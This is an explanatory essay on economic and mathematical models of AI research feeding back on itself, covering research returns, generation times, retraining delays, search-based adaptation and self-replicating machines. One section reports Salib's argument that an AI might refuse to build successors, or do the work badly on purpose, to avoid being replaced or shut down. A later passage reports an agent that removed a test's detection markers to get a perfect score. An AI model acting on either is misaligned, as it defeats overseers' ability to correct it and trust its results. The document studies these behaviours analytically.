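Here η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology improves by 1%, and μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks for the same improvement. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that λ/β exceed 1. The capability condition is new, and a high return on efficiency can't make up for a low return on capability, or the reverse.

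If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output. Suppose σ is 0.5 and only people can do 10% of the tasks. Even unlimited AI labour on the other 90% then raises research output to at most 100 times what the same people could achieve alone. This increase is enormous, but it happens only once, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the chips can't run any more artificial researchers than before. A company with 1,000 human researchers, and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, can never have the equivalent of more than 2,000. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower progress.

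With an efficiency return of 1.5 and σ at 0.5, the share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink by about a fifth each time efficiency doubles for progress to accelerate. People always keep some research tasks in Tadepalli's model, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli finds efficiency more likely than capability to fall short. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so meeting both the efficiency and capability conditions might not be enough in practice.

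### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the core loop.

With the earlier loop total of 1.25, each 1% gain in efficiency raises efficiency's own growth rate by 0.25%. If the same gain weakens the link from efficiency to broad capabilities by 0.3%, growth in broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up. This could happen if software alone is enough for superhuman work on algorithms, while other jobs depend on data that nobody has collected. The split is unlikely to be so clean in practice. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that an acceleration would cover many tasks whose results are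 easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and that some of the progress would later spread to other work.

Even within AI research, AI probably helps with some parts much more than others, so progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a thousandfold improvement cuts it to just over 50. The total can't fall below 50 while the other process stays the same, so the spurt ends unless AI starts improving that one too.

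Some methods are also already close to their limits. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip use 50% of its capacity, perfect ones would only double the speed. Spurts of progress are most likely in work whose results take little time and computing power to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less likely in work whose results take a lot, such as designing a new architecture. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be poor evidence that the acceleration will last.

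### Reasons for an AI not to build its successor

All of these models assume that an AI that can help build a better AI will do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it might have good reason to refuse. A more capable machine with different goals would be dangerous to the older machine for the same reason it is dangerous to people. It might take the older machine's resources or shut it down. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

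An AI could try to avoid the danger by training its successor on the same objective, but a system can learn a goal that differs from its training objective. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half of them were useless. A successor might likewise learn a goal its maker doesn't share, and an AI would find it about as hard as people do to identify the goal of a network with billions of parameters.

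Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains abilities. Salib thinks it will probably recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and later learn how to make a successor share its goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if AIs get to choose. Competition could push AIs to build successors anyway, as it may push people now, but he argues that AIs could cooperate more easily than people to prevent this.

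AI doesn't currently make this choice, which is the main weakness of the argument as applied to these models. Burtsev stresses that the loop is a property of a whole research organisation, and that organisation can include people who decide when to train the next model. AI that writes code and runs experiments strengthens the loop even if people make all of those decisions. The AI could weaken the loop only by refusing such work or doing it badly on purpose. That would lower the share of improvements passed on, perhaps enough to bring the reproduction number below 1, but companies would have a strong incentive to detect the behaviour and train it away.

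Salib accepts that an AI would go ahead if it hadn't recognised the danger or if it had learned to pass on its goals. He also considers it relatively safe for an AI to run on faster hardware, although he doesn't rule out that the extra speed would change its goals. Software that runs an unchanged model on fewer chips seems similarly safe, and the savings add to A as other efficiency gains do.

The objection would matter more if AI directed the research and people could no longer check its work. The core loop would probably be strongest then, because human labour would no longer limit it.

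## Estimates of how strong the research loop is now

In 2026 people still direct AI research, although AI writes most of the code. Whether this research already speeds itself up depends on two numbers. The first, r, is the returns to research effort. The second, x, is the percentage by which total research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. With chips and staff held fixed, progress accelerates if r times x exceeds 1. Under full automation x is 1, so progress accelerates if r exceeds 1.

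### Output growth divided by input growth

Economists can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. In the Jones model, a constant growth rate means that extra research effort has exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_R that of research effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures both kinds of growth in older industries. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density still grew much faster than research effort, at about 35% a year compared with about 7%, so r was around 5. Chip progress didn't explode, because denser chips did very little of the research into the next ones, so x was close to zero.

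The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency has improved. Their central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Language models have the highest value, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

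Paper counts are a crude measure of research input. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that inspired the residual connections used in language models. The output data are also crude, with one average growth rate per field instead of yearly figures. The estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that r is more reliable than λ and β individually.

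They also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing power 3.7-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. This estimate ignores ideas from universities, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

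All these figures assume that AI researchers don't also need more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and the supply of chips is fixed, every estimate should be divided by three. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models would then fall to about 0.6. Whether this adjustment is justified depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power.

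### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of software efficiency would then take 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

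The timing depends heavily on that unrealistic λ. If r stays the same but λ is 0.75, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 30 months instead of 17. The timing also depends on r staying constant while efficiency rises about 360-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

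The starting pace, on the other hand, may be too slow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The 17-month figure for the first doubling doesn't account for a jump of that size, which would shorten it.

The estimates of r use training efficiency, the computing power needed to create a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some improvements help much more at large scale, so part of the progress credited to software may have come from extra chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made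 after a model's initial training, such as better tools, and including them could make r higher.

### The Cunningham calibration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities.

**The return to research, r, is about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the chips used for experiments, so r is ln 3 divided by ln 3. Each of these rates is debatable. A much higher estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and would raise r to 2.1. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year would reduce it to 0.83. Staff counts include many people who do no research, and the calculation leaves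 out the recent growth in research done by AI. If that growth has made total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, r is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Across models, computing power used in training goes with gains of this size, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If better algorithms need bigger training runs to raise capability this much, 6.5 is too high for a company with a fixed number of chips.

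**The effect of capability on research is unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, an extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this condition.

To see how far away that is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The difference is 16 points. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period, and that by the end it had made them four times as productive, as a survey at Anthropic suggested. The gain per point is then:

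$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

That is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The real gain is likely to be below 9%, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and because research also needs computing power, so making people more productive raises research effort by a smaller factor.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity grew by only 30% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent gain would be about 14% a point, almost at the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. If r is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists behind the calibration, describe it as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

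### What AI companies report

The fourfold figure comes from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the figure is based on a Slack poll of 130 people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the poll asked. Taken strictly, fourfold productivity would mean that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay guesses that the true multiplier is about 1.55.

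Redwood's rough formula raises this labour speed-up to the power 0.55, because faster staff would still share the same computing power for experiments. A fourfold labour speed-up makes algorithmic research 2.15 times as fast. Algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress in this formula, so overall AI progress becomes 1.75 times as fast. A labour speed-up of 1.55 times makes overall progress only about 18% faster.

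Anthropic's later statements are also evidence against the strict reading. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report says AI has made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had better models by then than in April, so a real fourfold speed-up in the spring looks unlikely.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, the share doesn't directly measure the gain in productivity. If AI did 26% of a team's work instantly but didn't help with the rest, the team would finish about 1.35 times as fast.

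The amount of code is an even less direct measure. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, so more code doesn't bring a proportional gain in research.

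Research judgement may matter more, because it is harder to automate. In a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also counts the workdays' worth of tasks its agents complete. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this count measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

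All of these figures come from companies with an interest in how capable their models look. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### What outsiders have measured

METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about value as well as speed, because people often use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median answer was that AI made work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. When METR used the same wording for three dates, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in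 March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

These estimates are people's own guesses, though an outside organisation collected them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier findings on this kind of error, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

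Those findings came from a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, and people overestimated how much it helped by 40 percentage points on average. In February 2026, METR published a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, which Dubach summarises in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Programmers from the first trial finished 18% sooner with AI and new recruits 4% sooner, but the margins of error for both groups include a slowdown.

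The follow-up probably underestimates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those may well be the tasks where AI helps most. METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to reduce this problem. The existing trials measured ordinary programming with tools from 2025, so they can't show how much newer models help with AI research.

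Taking the survey and trials together, the best estimate of technical workers' gain from AI in early 2026 seems to be between 1.2 and 2 times. Staff at AI companies may gain more, because they use the newest models heavily and METR found higher estimates among heavy users. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

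### Partial and full automation

Ho and Whitfill find an r of 1.2 to 1.9, while Cunningham and colleagues find a loop too weak to sustain itself. Both can be right, because r is enough to determine whether the loop sustains itself only when research is fully automated. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues estimates how far x has risen while people still do much of the research.

The table shows r times x for several estimates of the productivity gain. For the first three rows, x is the logarithm of that gain, divided by 16 points and multiplied by 6.5. Acceleration requires r times x to be above 1.

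| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's guess) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Full automation | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

With people still involved, the only result above 1 comes from combining Anthropic's poll with the highest central estimate of r. The loop is therefore probably still below the threshold, possibly far below it. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching the threshold, but they cite the Cunningham calibration for this, so their view isn't independent confirmation.

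The rows differ so much that x could rise quickly as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to track x without relying on self-reported productivity. In their model, the gain in research effort per point on the index equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and practically all of it if the factor is 0.15.

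In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, so this growth is better evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful than an opinion poll would be. But a share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. The calculation needs the current share, which OpenAI's figure doesn't give.

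## How long each round of improvement takes

The strength of a feedback loop measures how much one round of improvement adds to the next. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, which ecologists call the generation time. For animals, this is the average age of parents when their young are born. If every female leaves two surviving daughters, mice with a generation time of three months multiply 16-fold in a year, while elephants with a generation time of 25 years take 25 years to double.

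For AI, generation time is the time between an improvement and the successor that uses it. The Jones model leaves out this delay, so in the model a new algorithm speeds up research the moment someone discovers it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind make a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

### Adding up the time to infinity

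Ord begins with smooth growth and a test for whether it has a singularity. Let f(A) be the yearly gain when capability is A. Climbing a small distance dA then takes dA/f(A) years, so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total time is finite and the yearly gain f(A) stays above zero at every level of A, the curve becomes vertical at t*. If the gain falls to zero, growth stalls. Starting from A = 1, the total is exactly one year for f(A) = A² and infinite for f(A) = A, which is exponential growth.

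The test also confirms that growth proportional to A log A has no singularity, because the integral up to a level A grows like log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but without limit. Capability is then a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power eᵗ. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, but it always remains finite.

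Ord finds this equation plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' findings accumulate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That is a good reason to expect hyperbolic growth to end eventually, but it isn't evidence for A log A. Only a narrow range of equations gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity, and a little duplicated research could slow growth to below exponential.

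### Why the rounds must shrink to nothing

Real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI improvement can take months.

With rounds, the growth equation becomes:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If f(A) = A² again and A starts at 1, the smooth version reaches infinity after a year. With rounds of one year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the fifth. This is still super-exponential growth, but however steep f is, A can't reach infinity on any date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each has added a finite amount.

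Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary and proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the second fails, A never passes some finite level, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

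Generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink fast enough, since infinitely many of them fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total length is infinite. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly, so the second series produces no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter than 1/n, a gain of only 1/n per round is enough for a singularity.

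Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles almost 11 times during the fifth round, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but a singularity never occurs.

An r above 1 still means acceleration when improvement comes in rounds. But the earlier example with an r of 1.5 fitted infinitely many doublings into 6.3 years, which is impossible if each improvement has to wait for a training run of some minimum length.

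The theorem's two conditions concern all future rounds, so no finite record of measurements can confirm or rule them out. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be speeding up, but continuing that pattern forever would not lead to a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

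Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, though its reliability has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, could become infinite in a similar way. That would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task being measured, but the system could still be worse than people at learning or creative work.

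### What keeps a round from getting shorter

In AI research, the length of a round of improvement depends heavily on what is being improved. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving a model's initial training takes months. Replacing the ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold would probably run out of useful changes unless the model improved too.

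Training is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. When software efficiency doubles, companies can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. The note's central estimate is that efficiency must double five times for the pace of software research to double. A sixth doubling would halve training time as well, so acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

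The delay is much larger if full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In one of Forethought's simulations, software would reach infinity in five months without retraining. With retraining, it would take 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30. All these calculations assume that retraining can become faster without limit, provided that companies can spread the work across enough chips. Ord instead expects training times to reach some minimum, in which case the theorem rules out software reaching infinity.

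Experiments have a minimum length too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips run faster or the method improves. Better tools might make later rounds much shorter, so Trammell doesn't treat this minimum as a fixed physical limit. But a singularity would require it to fall to zero.

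It is especially hard to imagine rounds of improvement getting shorter without limit when each round requires manufacturing chips. Ord uses Solomonoff's idea of AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time to the next, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But by the 27th doubling, factories would have to produce a new generation of chips in less than a second.

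### A year of shrinking rounds

Suppose the first round of AI improvement takes 26 weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one week. Each round makes AI 20% more capable.

| Round | Length in weeks | Ends in week | Capability (start = 1) | Yearly growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 1.20 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 13 | 39 | 1.44 | 2.1-fold |
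| 3 | 6.5 | 45.5 | 1.73 | 4.3-fold |
| 4 | 3.25 | 48.8 | 2.07 | 18-fold |
| 5 | 1.6 | 50.4 | 2.49 | 340-fold |
| 6 and later | 1 | 51.4 for round 6 | 2.99 after round 6 | 13,000-fold |

Without the one-week floor, all the rounds together would take 52 weeks and end in a singularity. With the floor, the rounds stop shrinking after about 50 weeks, and at the end of the year AI is only three times as capable as at the start.

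From then on, growth is exponential. Capability doubles every 3.8 weeks, compared with every 99 weeks at the pace of the first round, and after two years it is about 39,000 times its starting level. If each round instead added a fixed 20% of the starting level, growth would be linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter, and capability would be 12.6 times its starting level after two years.

If rounds could not get shorter than four weeks, instead of one, the final growth rate would fall from 13,000-fold to about 11-fold a year. All of these rates are on the high side, because they assume that a round of a few weeks or less achieves as much as the first one did in half a year. If ideas get harder to find, the gain per round may shrink long before the rounds stop getting shorter.

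Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Growth would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortened the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter. Eventually it would level off, forming an S-curve. Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without a singularity. Even if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

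### The limit that delay sets

Burtsev's model, the source of the reproduction number, also includes a delay before an improvement leads to faster research. However fast the research itself runs, the delay limits how quickly the effect of a small improvement can grow:

$$\text{growth rate of the effect} < \frac{\ln(\text{reproduction number})}{\text{delay}}$$

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit on the growth rate is 0.81 per year. The effect can then grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, through two rounds of multiplying by 1.5. If the delay is a tenth of a year, the limit is 4.05 per year, and ten rounds can make the effect about 58 times as large.

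Speeding up research brings growth closer to the limit but never past it. If the delay is half a year and progress uses up ideas, making research about 2% less productive each week, the effect grows by 34% a year. With research running ten times as fast, the effect grows by 97% a year, and no further speed-up can raise that rate above 125%.

The limit applies to the extra effect of a small improvement, not to AI's total capability. Burtsev assumed the half-year delay rather than measuring it. In his simulations, the secretive laboratories were slower than the open ones despite their shorter delay of 0.3 years.

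### Adapting by selection, learning and search

How fast a population adapts depends on how many generations it needs and how long each one takes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes.

Insects that lay eggs on high or low ground illustrate their model. Eggs on low ground die in wet years, and eggs on high ground die in dry years. A lineage that laid all its eggs on high ground would die out in the first dry year. If 60% of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run lays 60% of its eggs on high ground.

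Let p be the probability of a wet year and f the share of eggs that a lineage lays on high ground. Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth that the lineage loses per generation, on average, because f differs from p:

$$\text{growth regret} = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose the share of wet years rises from 40% to 60%, but most insects still lay 40% of their eggs on high ground. Their growth regret is 0.081, which means their numbers are multiplied each generation by a factor about 8% smaller than the best possible. Laying 50% of their eggs there would cut the regret by three quarters, because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best share, 60%.

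In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, insects never change their behaviour, and the population adapts only through selection, as insects that already lay 60% of their eggs on high ground outbreed the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, insects that lay a different share also learn, moving a fixed fraction of the way towards 60% in each generation and passing the improvement on to their offspring. In agent-directed evolution, these insects first try one or more variants of their behaviour and keep the best, then learn as they do in Lamarckian evolution.

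In the simulations, one insect in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour. Learning closes 10% of the gap, and a variant closes a random fraction of it, up to half. The table shows the average number of generations each mechanism needs.

| Regret left | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search with 1 variant | Search with 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
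| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the time selection takes passes before the rare type becomes common. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share of well-adapted insects adds about 28 generations. If there are none at the start, they never appear, because the model has no mutations.

Search always beats learning alone in the long run, because it adds to the same learning. But learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes a large enough fraction of the gap per generation:

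$$\text{fraction closed by learning} > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

Here Δ is the initial growth regret of the badly adapted insects. When Δ is 0.081, the threshold is 7.8%, which is below the simulated learning rate of 10%. If learning closes only 1% of the gap, the population needs 223 generations to remove 99% of its regret, compared with 145 under selection alone. Slow learning is worse than none here because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection for the better one.

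These figures support Farmer and Belin's prediction that artificial organisms would evolve very fast, but only when time is measured in generations. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 145 generations in about two days. AI agents that need 6.2 generations would take about a year and a half if each generation required a three-month training run, and about six weeks if each generation took a week. The model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so it can't predict calendar dates.

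The model also makes search look easier than it usually is, because every variant moves in the right direction and the evaluator always identifies the best one. On the other hand, improvements in the model never make later learning or search more effective, so it leaves out the self-sustaining acceleration that the growth models describe.

### When more attempts help

Lo and Zhao represent a problem's difficulty by the largest fraction of the gap that a single variant can close. On the easiest problems a variant can close almost all of the gap, while on hard ones even the luckiest variant closes little of it. The table shows how much of the gap typically remains after one round of search, before any learning.

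| Variants per generation | Easy problem (one variant can close up to 100%) | Hard problem (one variant can close up to 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.56% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.0056% | 90% |

More attempts at the easy problem make it increasingly likely that one lands extremely close to the target. But the best of 10,000 attempts at the hard problem is hardly better than the best of ten, and further progress depends on completing more generations.

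In September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 AI agents working in parallel had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, the search took about 88 hours, and writing the proof in a computer-checkable form and verifying it took another 17. Lo and Zhao cite this as an example of search that puts speed ahead of cost. But one success isn't enough to tell whether 1,000 agents would have taken much longer.

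Search can also lengthen a generation. Extra variants need not take more time if agents test them all in parallel, but each one adds time if agents test them one after another. Suppose learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and testing a variant takes 5% as long as learning does. Agents then progress fastest by testing nine variants per generation on the easiest problems, five if a variant can close at most half the gap, and three if it can close at most a fifth. If a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, agents progress faster without searching.

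### Fast progress towards the wrong target

The evaluator that picks the best variant may have the wrong target. Suppose the insects should lay 60% of their eggs on high ground, but search and learning steer them from 40% towards 80%. By the evaluator's measure, they improve in every generation, just as fast as they would with the correct target. Their true growth regret falls as they approach 60%, then rises to 0.105, which is worse than the 0.081 they started with. Testing more variants gets them to 80% sooner but can't reveal that 80% is wrong, because the evaluator scores every variant against the same wrong target.

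Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it, without fixing the problem.

Selection can eventually correct such a mistake, because it depends on how many offspring survive, not on the evaluator's score. The few insects that stayed at 60% outbreed those at 80%, and if they start as one in 10,000, they make up half the population after about 90 generations. If the mistaken target is 70%, this takes about 400 generations, because the smaller error gives the 60% insects less of an advantage.

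This correction works only if some of the population never followed the evaluator. A company that trained every version of its AI on the same flawed test would have no unaffected lineage to return to. People would have to notice the error by independently judging the AI's real results, as Lo and Zhao recommend, and faster search would give them less time to do so.

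## Machines that build machines, and the resources that limit them

Even if research never sped up, economic growth could become much faster if machines did every kind of work, including building more machines. The economy could then use its output to add machine workers as well as tools, and could grow as fast as its machines can copy themselves.

### When output can buy workers

A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers won't bake twice as much bread. Similarly, doubling an economy's capital (its buildings, equipment and other produced means of production) doesn't double its output if the workforce and technology stay the same. Economists often raise capital to a power of about 0.35 in their models, which means that doubling it increases output by only about 27%. But the amount of capital that wears out each year doubles. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital,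 and growth stops unless technology improves.

If machines can also bake, the owner can double the ovens and the bakers together and get twice as much bread. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Let M be the value of all machines, a the yearly output from each dollar's worth of them, s the share of output that people spend on new machines, and w the share of machines that wears out each year:

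$$\frac{dM}{dt} = (sa - w)M$$

The bracket doesn't depend on M, so growth is exponential. Suppose a is 0.5, s is 0.25 and w is 0.05. The stock of machines then grows by 7.5% a year and doubles every 9.2 years. With a fixed human workforce and the same starting values, the capital stock would also grow by 7.5% at first. But growth would slow to 3% once the stock had doubled, and stop once it had roughly quadrupled.

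If people reinvested all their output, the stock of machines would grow by 45% a year and double every year and a half. Growth could exceed that rate only if machines became cheaper or more productive, which would raise *a*. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI added a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 to a standard growth model and found that output grew by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Growth would accelerate further only if the robots also improved technology, as the growing population did in Kremer's loop.

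AI without robots could start a similar loop. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing office work. The proceeds would buy more chips, until another hour of expert advice was worth less than the chip time needed to produce it. Robots would extend the loop to physical work. The article suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could perhaps make 100 million to 1 billion human-sized robots a year. But output would stay constant, and at 100 million a year it would take about 80 years to make one robot for every person alive today. Exponential growth requires robots that also build the factories, mines and power stations.

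### Hanson's model of wages and growth

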